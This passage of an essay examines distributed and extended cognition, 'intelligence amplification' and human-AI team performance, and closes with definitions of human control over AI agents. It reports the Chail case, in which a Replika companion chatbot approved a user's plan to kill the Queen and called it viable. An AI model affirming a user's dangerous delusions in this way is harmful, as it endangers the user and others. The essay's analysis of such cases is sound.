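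By that definition even a thermostat has a memory, so a cockpit could have one without being intelligent. The definition still helps explain why a landing went wrong, since an investigator who looked only at the pilots' memories would overlook a card for the wrong weight. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, a follow-up in *Cognition, Technology & Work*, argues that Hutchins's account still falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint system.

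According to Keller and Bazerman, Hutchins also thinks that researchers who modelled the mind as a symbol-processing program had really modelled the symbols and tools that people invented to help them think. If he is right, the Logic Theorist had more in common with a navigation team and its charts than with the plotter's mind.

### When a notebook counts as memory

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers reached a similar view by starting with one person. They discuss the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape by 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 300 to choose and press a button that rotates it on the screen. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, not just to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process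 thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens partly outside. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

Their best-known example concerns two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum, finds the same address and goes there. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If Otto had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would go there instead, even if his brain were exactly the same. They conclude that his belief is partly in the notebook.

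Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* lists three conditions that Clark has given for counting a resource such as a notebook as part of a person's mind. The person must be able to rely on having the resource and typically use it. They must accept what it contains more or less automatically, as they would a clear memory. The information must also be easy to get at when needed. Clark and Chalmers also considered requiring that the person had consciously endorsed the information in the past, as Otto did when he wrote down the address. A guidebook on a library shelf fails most of these conditions, even if it gives the same address.

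The extended mind differs from distributed cognition in who does the thinking. Otto's notebook extends his mind and would hold no beliefs without him. In the cockpit, the memory belongs to the whole system, and an airline can replace both pilots without changing how the cockpit remembers its speeds. Researchers who use distributed cognition today still describe systems without putting one person at the centre. For example, *Channels and Substrates* (Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher, 2026) studies people who analyse data together on several devices. It treats a glance at a colleague, a note on paper and a gesture on a tablet as the same kind of event, a transfer of information from one medium to another.

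### Does coupling make something a part?

Adams and Aizawa begin their criticism with a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They argue that close interaction with a thinking thing doesn't make something part of its thinking. The nerve that makes a muscle contract is coupled to the muscle, but it isn't part of the muscle. To show that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, one would need to know what makes a process cognitive and show that the notebook is involved in such a process.

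Adams and Aizawa propose two conditions for thinking. First, it must involve "non-derived" content, which means representations that don't get their meaning from a social convention. A stop sign means "stop" only because people agreed that it should, and the writing in Otto's notebook also depends on convention, but a thought about a museum doesn't need anyone's agreement to be about a museum. Second, thinking must consist of certain kinds of causal process, which they believe psychologists have so far found only in brains.

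Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, applies the joke to a single brain cell. A neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but it can be part of a system that does. So the pencil's inability to think doesn't show that it isn't part of the mathematician's thinking. This is a good answer to the joke, but we still need a test of which things are parts, and the test has to exclude the power station that supplies the content filter. Adams and Aizawa have this problem too, since they admit that psychologists have no well-established theory of what makes something cognitive.

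In 2004, the philosopher Robert Rupert offered a more modest alternative, usually called embedded cognition. On this view, thinking takes place inside the person but depends heavily on tools and surroundings, often in ways we don't notice. Otto believes that his notebook contains the address, looks it up, and only then believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Rupert argued that this explains everything the extended mind explains without a new theory of where minds end. He also pointed out that human memory has quirks that notebooks lack. People tend to remember a word better if they came up with it than if they read it, while a notebook preserves both equally well.

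Clark and Chalmers had already considered an explanation like Rupert's, and thought it took "one step too many". We don't explain Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory contained the address, and Otto uses his notebook just as routinely. Later supporters of the extended mind answered the point about quirks differently, saying that a tool doesn't have to resemble the brain and may be useful because it is different. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, gives the example of actors at the Globe Theatre, who kept a huge number of parts in mind with the help of props, written plots and the layout of the stage. But if the tool needn't work like a brain, the parity principle no longer explains why it counts as part of the thinking, and Adams and Aizawa can again ask for a test.

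No experiment on Otto could easily settle this, because both sides expect him to get lost without his notebook. They disagree about which description of him is simpler and more useful. For someone who designs a cockpit or investigates a crash, it hardly matters whether the markers are part of a memory or something that memory depends on. It matters more for classification, since on Rupert's view the only thinkers in a cockpit are the two pilots.

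### Tools that answer back

Otto's notebook contains only what he wrote in it, but a language model can give him an address he never knew, argue with him about whether the exhibition is worth seeing, and plan the trip while he sleeps. These abilities raise problems for both sides of the debate.

Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is now out of date. To show that brains process information differently from machines, they listed devices such as DVD players, mobile phones and personal computers, and observed that none could process language, recognise faces in varied conditions or do what the brain does when a person drives a car. Computers now do all three. They may do them very differently from brains, so the general claim could still be true, but defending it now requires comparing the processes themselves.

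The requirement of non-derived content also gives a less clear answer for language models than for notebooks. Adams and Aizawa argue that people can decide what a yellow flag means because they can pick out the flag, whereas nobody can pick out a set of neurons and agree on what their firing will mean. Engineers can pick out any number inside a neural network, but they don't normally assign it a meaning. Training sets the numbers, and researchers then have to work out what, if anything, they represent. By this reasoning, the inside of a language model is a better candidate for thought than the ink in Otto's notebook.

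One might object that a model gets its meanings from human writing, which depends on conventions. Adams and Aizawa faced a similar objection about people, that nobody could picture the overlapping circles mathematicians use for sets unless someone had first invented the convention. They answered that this is a fact about the history of the mental picture and doesn't show that convention gives the picture its meaning. A defender of language models can say the same about training. If the defence works, the model is a thinker in its own right, but that doesn't make it part of the user's mind.

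In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that generative AI continues what people have always done, because it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" that freely include non-biological parts. Noller's *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (2025) similarly treats language models as constituents of human thought and action rather than outside influences on them, but it also discusses critics who find this tradition too optimistic. One of them, Jan Slaby, uses the term "mind invasion" for cases in which technology shapes people in ways they didn't choose. Otto's notebook served no corporate interests, but Haraldsen, another critic, points out that many digital tools do, and that these interests may conflict with the user's.

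Other writers have invented new terms because the old ones don't seem to fit. In 2024 Massimo Chiriatti and colleagues proposed calling AI "System 0". Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and System 0 is the outside layer that selects and arranges information before either begins. This describes a search engine or a news feed well, but fits less well when a person asks a model to find flaws in an argument they already have, because the model's work then comes after the person's.

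Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin "midtended" for something between an intended act and an extended one. They imagine someone at a conference who can't find the word to describe a philosopher's writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and finishes the sentence. The opinion is the speaker's, but the colleague supplied one of the words. Software that completes sentences can do this continually, and may have learned the speaker's style from years of emails. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo count the software's contributions as part of the person's intentional process.

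They describe such cases by width and depth. Width is how much context the software takes into account, from the last letter to everything the person has ever written. Depth is how finely the person's and the software's contributions are interleaved. In a conversation, people exchange complete remarks, while the processes inside a brain are too fine for the person to notice. Midtended thinking is in between, as when a person accepts or rejects suggestions a few words at a time.

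With older tools, ease of use was a sign that the user was in control, but it is no longer a reliable one. A blind person's cane seems to become part of the body because it responds only to its user. A smart tennis racket that corrected the player's swing might feel just as natural, even though it would be anticipating the player's movements and changing the stroke without the player fully realising it.

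### Believing something together

Osler applies distributed cognition to a criminal case. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with Sarai, a companion chatbot made with the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin from the Sith, the villains of *Star Wars*, it responded approvingly. It also told him he was well trained and that the plan was viable.

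Osler calls this a distributed delusion, a false belief that a person and a chatbot sustain between them. The chatbot is a tool that stores and develops the user's ideas, like a notebook, but the user also treats it as another person, whose agreement makes the ideas seem more real. A notebook could have preserved Chail's story about himself, but it couldn't have agreed with it. Osler compares this with a long-married couple who piece together a memory in conversation, each adding details and reassuring the other that this is how it was.

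Clinicians diagnosed Chail with delusions. The case can't show how he would have acted without the chatbot, and it doesn't show that the delusion was partly in the software. Rupert could say that Chail was deluded and that the chatbot encouraged him, just as a friend might have. But Osler's description does point to a problem that discussions of AI "hallucinations" usually leave out, because they focus on falsehoods that a model invents and a person believes. Here the falsehood came from Chail, so checking the model's output for invented facts might not have been enough to catch the problem.

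Osler thinks a process can be distributed to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how much information goes back and forth between the person and the tool, how far the person trusts the tool, how personal the tool is and how much it changes the person's thinking. Otto's notebook scores highly on these measures, while a metro map that a tourist uses for a few days does not. A chatbot that someone consults every evening about their own life could score higher than the notebook on most of them.

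### Is an independent reasoner still an extension of its user?

A lawyer could store her notes in a language model and ask for them back, which would make it much like Otto's notebook. She could also let it finish her sentences, which would be midtended cognition. If she instead gave an AI agent a legal question in the evening and found a complete argument in the morning, including steps that had never occurred to her, the agent would have done the reasoning.

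The model is always available and easy to use, so whether it meets Clark's conditions depends on whether the lawyer accepts its answers automatically. A careless lawyer accepts the model's argument without reading it closely, while a careful one checks it as she would a colleague's, and Clark explicitly contrasts other people's opinions with one's own memory. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, which Osler mentions, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and the judge found that the resulting brief contained invented citations and quotations. Oddly, by the condition of automatic acceptance, this lawyer had a better claim to an extended mind than a colleague who looked up every citation.

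The condition of past endorsement, which Clark and Chalmers left uncertain, made sense for Otto because he had already judged the information when he wrote it down. When he trusts his notebook, he is trusting his own earlier judgment. A person who automatically accepts a model's reasoning has never judged it, so the condition matters a great deal for a tool that produces new conclusions. If we require it, the lawyer's stored notes can be part of her mind, but the argument that arrived overnight is not, at least until she has understood and accepted it.

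A supporter of the extended mind could reply that people don't endorse their hunches in advance either. Hunches come from processes that we can't inspect, and we still call them our own. By the parity principle, an answer from outside the brain should count too. But a brain belongs to only one person, while the same model may also be helping the lawyer's opponent, and it would be strange to count it as part of both their minds. Her private notes and instructions could extend her mind, while the model itself would be more like a colleague with many clients.

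This makes distributed cognition the better fit for most independent reasoners. It already includes other people as parts of a system, so nobody has to call the plotter an extension of the observers. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to people and AI. They compare natural, artificial and hybrid systems by degrees of cognition, from single cells to brains and robots, without first deciding which of them really think. They use "humanbot" for a person and an AI system that are tightly coupled but remain distinct agents.

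Their map also includes hybrids with only one active partner. A slime mould, a brainless organism that spreads as a network of tubes, can find a short path through a maze. The walls don't contain the answer, but without them the mould would spread irregularly and solve nothing. Otto and his notebook are similar, since only Otto does anything by himself. But the lawyer and her agent can both reason, so it makes more sense to ask how they divide the work than which of them the thinking belongs to.

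### If the whole thinks, is it artificial?

Even if Clark and Hutchins are right that some combinations of people and machines think, that alone wouldn't make those combinations artificial intelligences. If Otto replaced his notebook with a chatbot that only returned what he had told it, the result would be a human mind with an artificial part, and calling Otto an AI would be misleading.

The argument for extended minds doesn't require the person to be at the centre. Imagine an AI agent that runs a company's purchasing and asks a member of staff whenever it can't read a supplier's handwriting. The member of staff is always available and replies within seconds, and the agent accepts every answer. If reading the handwriting would count as part of the agent's thinking when its own software did it, the parity principle implies that it still counts when a person does it. On this view, the whole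 system would be an extended artificial mind with a human part. This is probably the clearest case for calling a system that includes people "AI", but it assumes that the agent has a mind to extend, which Adams and Aizawa would want proved first.

A navigation team computes a position without a person or program at its centre. Nobody calls the team an AI, because people take the bearings and draw the lines. Hutchins thinks that a single description of what has to be computed fits every known technical form of human navigation, whatever the tools. The same description would presumably fit a ship that steered itself with cameras and a satellite receiver. So even an accurate description of the whole computation isn't enough to determine whether the system is artificial; we also need to know which steps people carry out.

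The content filter is more like the ship than like Otto. The model doesn't extend any reviewer's mind, since no reviewer sees most of the posts it scores. The reviewers are more than a reading aid for the model, because they can disagree with its scores and their verdicts change it. The filter as a whole may work out which posts break the rules without being either an extended human mind or an artificial one. Critics who believe that thinking happens only inside individual heads would have to say that the reviewers think, that the model might, and that "the filter decided" is shorthand for what the reviewers and the model did together.

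## Is "intelligence amplification" a better name?

If the content filter is neither an extended human mind nor an artificial one, it may need a different name. One candidate, "intelligence amplification", is about as old as "artificial intelligence". In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the main figures in cybernetics, proposed machines that would amplify people's intelligence as cranes amplify their strength. In 2026 the writer Dan Davies asked whether people should go back to Ashby's term. It implies that a person is involved and leaves open whether the machine thinks. But it also suggests that the intelligence starts with the person and that the machine increases it, and neither is always true.

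### Problem solving as selection

*Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) begins with the limits of human ability. Nobody scored above 200 on the intelligence tests of the time, so a civilisation that had grown too complicated to understand could not expect a new Archimedes to sort it out. The Romans had a similar problem with heavy work, which breeding stronger slaves wouldn't have solved but the steam engine later did. A workman in Ashby's day could supply about a tenth of a horsepower with his muscles but could control a thousand. Ashby calculated that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

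Ashby argued that finding an answer means selecting it, because producing possible answers is easy. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 characters, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so about 73 binary digits are enough to write any of them. Air molecules turn left or right when they collide. If we read those turns as binary digits, the equation appears more than 100,000 times a second in one cubic centimetre of air. A child might also doodle it by accident, but might equally doodle that the sum is 2. Ashby described a child who learns some mathematics as "not more but less productive", because the child stops writing the wrong versions.

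Critics said that a machine could select only what its designer had made it select, and so could never outdo the designer. Ashby compared them to medieval engineers who thought that no machine could give out more work than a man put in. A stoker can keep a whole factory running because the process has two stages. He shovels coal into a furnace, and the burning coal then powers the factory. Selection can also work in two stages. A gardener selects a sieve, and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil.

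Ashby had already built a small machine, the homeostat, on this principle. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle, and part of the machine kept changing the boxes' settings until all four needles stayed in the middle. Ashby chose that goal, but he hadn't worked out in advance which of the roughly 300,000 random combinations of settings would meet it. The machine found one by rejecting those that failed.

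Trying every possibility would take far too long on larger problems. Ashby imagined a system with a thousand parts that each have a hundred possible settings, which makes 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If someone can test each part separately, there are only 100,000 settings to try, which takes a little over a day at one per second. He also expected knowledge of earlier problems to narrow the search, roughly as training does for a language model.

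In Ashby's design, a person specifies what would count as a solution, and the machine then rejects whatever doesn't qualify "without further reference to the designer". So an intelligence amplifier, in the original sense, doesn't need human involvement while it works.

### Counting selection in bits

Ashby measured selection in bits. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and every further bit doubles the number of options, so choosing one from N takes log₂ N bits. Suppose an engineer has to settle 20 yes-or-no questions about a new bridge. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible designs, and choosing one of them takes 20 bits. If a model reduces them to a shortlist of eight and the engineer picks one, the work divides like this:

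model: log₂ (1,048,576 / 8) = log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits

engineer: log₂ 8 = 3 bits

The engineer's 3 bits have led to a 20-bit choice, though only if the model left a good design on the shortlist. The model's and the engineer's contributions must add up to the total. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook from the same year, Ashby points out that a 2-bit selection and a 3-bit selection can't together identify a card in a pack of 52, which takes 5.7 bits.

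Bits measure how far someone has narrowed a set of options, not how much the choice matters, so the model's 85% share of the bits doesn't mean that it made 85% of the decision. The engineer's choice from the shortlist counts as 3 bits whether the seven rejected designs would have collapsed or were only a little more expensive. In Ashby's own example, he hesitates between two plumbers (1 bit) and his secretary then finds the right number among 50,000 in the directory (15.6 bits), but nobody would say that the secretary made the bigger decision.

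The count also depends on which options we include. Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. If we treat the stamp as 15,000 printed dots with ten possible shades each, the answer is 15,000 × log₂ 10, or about 50,000 bits. If we treat it as the Queen's choice from three finished drawings, it is 1.6 bits. Likewise, if the bridge had 40 open questions instead of 20, the model's share would rise to 37 bits out of 40, even though the engineer would still pick one design from eight.

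A person who only approves or rejects a single proposal contributes at most one bit, and usually less. If the engineer approves 99 proposals in every 100, each verdict carries on average

−0.99 · log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 · log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

By this measure, the person contributes less as the model improves, even though someone who rejects only one in a hundred of its outputs may prevent a disaster by doing so.

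### Partners and trained people

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together more closely than in Ashby's design. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He looked things up, plotted graphs and told an assistant how to plot more of them. He once spent several hours putting six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that computers should do the routine work, while people set the goals, suggested hypotheses and judged the results. Licklider compared the two to a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, because the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food.

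Licklider distinguished this from systems that engineers had meant to make fully automatic. He wrote that the people who remain in those systems are there "more to help than to be helped", and suggested calling the systems "humanly extended machines". That description fits Waymo's remote assistants and the content filter's reviewers fairly well. He also thought symbiosis would probably be temporary. He was willing to concede that machines would do most of the thinking in the distant future, and guessed that the partnership might last 15 years, or 10, or 500.

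The engineer Douglas Engelbart took up Ashby's term two years later. He says in *Augmenting Human Intellect* that he first rejected it because he wasn't trying to increase anyone's natural intelligence. He changed his mind because a person with good tools could behave more intelligently than one without them. In his account, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a person and the language, tools and methods they have learned to use.

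To show how much tools matter, Engelbart's group tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slower, larger and less precise, and soon tired the hand. He suggested that if people had never had anything better, they would have kept fewer records and written out fewer long arguments, and society would have developed differently. He concluded that "artificial intelligence" had in a sense been developing for centuries, and by that standard the mail-order company of 1900, with its ledgers and trained clerks, was an early product of that development.

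Ashby and Engelbart used the same term for different things. Ashby's amplifier is a machine that can outdo its designer, while Engelbart's amplified intelligence can't exist without a person. Someone who replaces "artificial intelligence" with "intelligence amplification" still has to say whether the term covers the machine or the combined system of person and machine.

### Does someone always have to accept the work?

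Davies argues for the older term on the grounds that all work has to end somewhere, and someone has to decide whether it has succeeded, then either accept it or make changes and start again. Davies concludes that most applications always have a human in the loop, and that designers can only choose where to put the person and how often to ask them. On this view, a good AI system avoids wasting the person's time by presenting the candidates most likely to be acceptable.

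Davies also thinks people are well suited to the job. In another essay on Ashby, *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, he calls the human brain an extremely powerful detector of wrongness, probably far better than any program current computers can run. He also guessed that AI would need another advance as fundamental as neural networks to do some of the things people claimed for it. That guess now looks too pessimistic, at least for mathematics and programming, but his point about accepting the work doesn't depend on it.

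Davies makes an exception for formal proof. Proof-checking software such as Lean can test every step of an argument written in its own language, so a program that searches for a proof can stop by itself when it finds one. But he thinks a person may have to confirm that the program has proved the theorem people asked about.

One of Davies's readers objected that the decision can come too late. Software developers use "human in the loop" to mean someone who must approve a step *before* the system does something harmful or irreversible. If a company puts AI-written software straight into use and it publishes customers' credit card numbers, somebody will certainly reject it. That person is in the loop by Davies's definition, but the numbers will already be public. A separate problem is that a person who is asked in time may still miss the error.

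The argument also doesn't show that a person must decide when to stop, only that someone or something must. Part of the homeostat determined when its own search was over, and a company can use automated tests to determine whether to accept new software. Davies could reply that people chose the tests, and that a result only counts as good because somebody wants it. That may be true, but then the person contributes the goal, as in Ashby's design, and not the final decision.

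### Who proposes and who rejects in recent research

Several research papers from late 2026 include unusually exact accounts of what the people and the models did. *Designing Information in a Forest* (2026) says that its authors created and wrote all the proofs themselves and used OpenAI's models mainly to test ideas. When a model confirmed that a fast procedure they had hoped for didn't exist, they set out to prove a negative result instead. Here the people proposed ideas and the model helped reject them, the reverse of the arrangement Davies describes.

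Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote that AI had generated the main ideas behind the minimum spanning tree algorithm they published in November 2026, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the number of links without making random choices, which no earlier algorithm had done. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem, cited the algorithm the same month.

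This fits Davies's argument, since people did accept the work, but simplifying a proof takes much more than accepting or rejecting it. *Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* (2026) shows what simplifying can add. OpenAI's model Astra, "with very limited interaction", refuted a conjecture about networks, but its proof was complicated and didn't suggest a general technique. The authors simplified it many times, mostly in discussions among themselves, until they had a general method. They then gave the method to Astra, which found the particular functions they needed for a stronger result. This is close to Licklider's symbiosis, except that the machine contributed main ideas as well as routine work. Nobody knows what Astra would have found if the authors had just asked it to keep going.

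The person's share can be much smaller. *Minimal Absent Words Ten Years Later* (2026) presents a new algorithm for finding strings that don't occur in a text although all their shorter parts do. Anthropic's model Claude wrote both the algorithm and the paper, which includes every prompt the human author typed into Claude's programming tool. Some are prompts an editor might write. In one, the author asks Claude to make clear which ideas came from earlier work, and in another, nearly 71 hours after the first, asks how the algorithm's speed and memory use grow. The author adds that nobody would have attempted the work without AI. AI was therefore a very effective amplifier, but it is hard to say what the person contributed for it to amplify, other than the wish to have such an algorithm.

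Anthropic describes a similar case, in which an employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about the zeros of a function connected with prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When the employee told it to try again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new lower bound. Ashby had described selection as one party sending another the signals "reject, reject, accept". The employee's second message was more or less a single "reject", which carried hardly any information, though the work might have ended without it.

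Anthropic's work on 3-SAT is harder for Davies to explain. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each on three of the variables. In 1999 two computer scientists proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n. Whether this was true was a one-bit question that stayed open for 27 years. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. An internal Claude model discovered the algorithm. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), the paper states that Claude found the core of the algorithm without human intervention.

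Models also did much of the checking. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the paper's explanation that AI models wrote the formal proof for Lean, other copies of the same models reviewed it, and models compared it with the printed version. That comparison is close to the job Davies thought might still require a person. The website that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Anthropic still had to make the important decision to publish the result, though this added nothing to the algorithm.

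Mathematics is unusual because software can check the answers, as Davies says. But Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, so Davies could fairly say that they were in the loop. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's models, however, so models did some of the judging too. And if Claude chooses the method, runs the experiments and interprets them, it would be odd to call the result the supervisor's amplified intelligence. We don't usually describe a scientist's discovery that way just because the head of the laboratory approved the project.

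### Better than the person, or better than both?

An amplifier should at least help its users do better than they would without it. Many researchers now set a higher standard. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) defines "hybrid intelligence" as a combination of people and machines that achieves goals neither could reach alone. The two standards are easy to confuse. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) states that people and AI together can surpass either in isolation, but one finding it cites is that mixed teams did better than all-human teams. This shows only that the mixed teams met the lower standard, because the AI might have done better still without the people.

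A simple calculation shows how a combination can fall between the two. Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 72% of the questions and both wrong on 2%, and they disagree on the other 26%. If the doctor settles these disagreements correctly in a proportion p of cases, the accuracy of the pair is

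0.72 + 0.26p

If the doctor settles disagreements by tossing a coin, p is 0.5 and the pair is right 85% of the time, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the 90% from always following the model. To beat the model, the doctor has to settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly, which requires some idea of when the model is likely to be wrong.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average across 370 effect sizes, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

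The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46. When the AI did better, adding people made the result worse by 0.54. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

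The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, such as classifying an image, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks, such as writing a text. However, only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance. Most of these experiments used much weaker models than those of 2026. But if the pattern still holds, including people will reduce performance on more tasks as models overtake them, unless designers find better ways to combine the two.

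### The rise and decline of chess teams

A year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov organised a match in which both players could consult a computer. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Both players had an amplifier, but the weaker one gained more from it because the machines cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

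In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, defeating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse one. Such teams became known as "centaurs", and writers used them for years as evidence that people and AI would do best together. Akata and colleagues still listed centaur chess among the early successes in 2020.

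By then it was a poor example, because chess programs had kept improving and a player who overruled a good one usually chose a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think, nearly all games between the best players now end in draws. The centaurs' advantage had lasted less than twenty years, which is within the range Licklider guessed for symbiosis in general.

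Chess may not be a good guide to other kinds of work. Ashby thought it unusually hard for a machine, because one move can completely change the value of a position, whereas in many practical problems a small change has a small effect. But a game of chess is also unusually easy to judge, because the rules determine who has won, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. A government choosing a pensions policy has no rules that determine whether it chose well, and it cannot practise millions of times, so people may remain useful in that work for much longer.

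### Recent experiments

In newer experiments, people still often do better with AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose difficult cases. Those with conventional resources scored 75% on average. Others used a system based on a language model, which compared its assessment with theirs and pointed out the differences. They scored 85% if they saw the model's assessment first and 82% if they gave their own first. The model alone scored 90%. The difference between the pairs and the model alone wasn't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the clinicians lowered the model's score, but it gives no sign that they raised it.

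Members of the public got much less out of the models. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help (*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, 2025, published in a medical journal in 2026). When given the descriptions directly, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than a group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some left out important symptoms, and others failed to pick out the right suggestion from the model's answers. In Ashby's terms, the right answer was often on the shortlist, but people got the final 1 or 2 bits of selection wrong.

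Many studies of AI at work, including *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), don't test the model alone. In that study, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, either alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI did 0.24 standard deviations better, and individuals with AI did 0.37 better. So one person with AI could do at least as well as two people without it. This is strong evidence of amplification, but it doesn't show whether the AI needed the person.

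A firm that wants the best diagnosis or product should compare the combined system with whichever does better alone, the person or the machine. A patient who has to decide for herself, or a doctor who must by law sign the prescription, can't hand the whole task to a model, so it makes more sense for them to ask whether they do better with the model than without it.

### The designer's view and the user's view

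Ashby admitted that in one sense no amplifier amplifies anything. A crane's designer knows that all the power that lifts the load comes from coal or oil, and none from the driver. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he compares an amplifier to a boy who seems strong only because his father does the lifting. But for someone who has to load a ship, the amplification is real. Ashby thought both views were right, and that designers should remember where the power comes from while users could forget it.

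The name "intelligence amplification" describes a system from the user's point of view. A clinician whose score rises from 75% to 85% can reasonably say that the software amplifies her judgement. Someone classifying the system is more like the crane's designer, and has to ask where the extra intelligence comes from. It might come from the model, from the people whose writing trained it, or from staff in another room. Another of Davies's readers ranks infrastructure projects with a scoring model, agrees a list with a boss, and takes it to an executive director, who makes the final choice. This reader points out that software could do either of the first two steps without making any difference to the director. The arrangement could equally well be called an amplifier of the director's intelligence whether two people, a computer or both produced the list.

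In the content filter, the managers are the users in this sense. Ashby calculated that a thermostat that takes 1,000 bits of selection to build, and then makes 36,500 one-bit corrections in a year, amplifies its owner's power to regulate by a factor of about 36. Similarly, a few managers write a content policy once, and the filter applies it to a million posts a day, far more than they could read. This amplifies the managers' power to select, but the system that amplifies it includes the reviewers as well as the model.

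## What does it mean for one part of a system to control another?

A few managers can use a content filter to apply their policy to a million posts a day, but only if the filter deletes the posts they want deleted. If it would delete the same posts whatever their policy, they have almost no control over it. But people use "control" for several different powers, and someone can have one without the others.

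### Four senses of control

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group who hands her email over to an AI agent. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, dozens of them an hour. Suppose a journalist asks for some unpublished results. The head of the group has set the goal of staying on good terms with the press while keeping unpublished work confidential. The agent chooses the action, a polite refusal. The university's IT department can stop the agent by cutting off its access to the mail server. The email provider's spam filter has shaped the agent's options by hiding a second message in which the journalist offered to wait for publication.

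The IT department can stop the agent but can't get it to write a better reply. The spam filter affected the result, although nobody at the email provider had any view about the journalist. Someone has the strongest claim to control if they set the goal that the agent's behaviour follows and can change that behaviour when it departs from the goal. If the head of the group only finds out about the replies months later, she has set a goal but can't do much about how the agent pursued it.

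*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" whose outcome isn't already certain, and to achieve them reliably. Wanting the sun to rise therefore doesn't count as controlling it. Control in this sense may not require power over any particular machine, and such power may not be enough. A farmer who controls his fields well but can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. Chin and colleagues also point out that control is relative to a person and a level. The head of the research group could give up control over the wording of her emails and still control what outsiders learn about her research.

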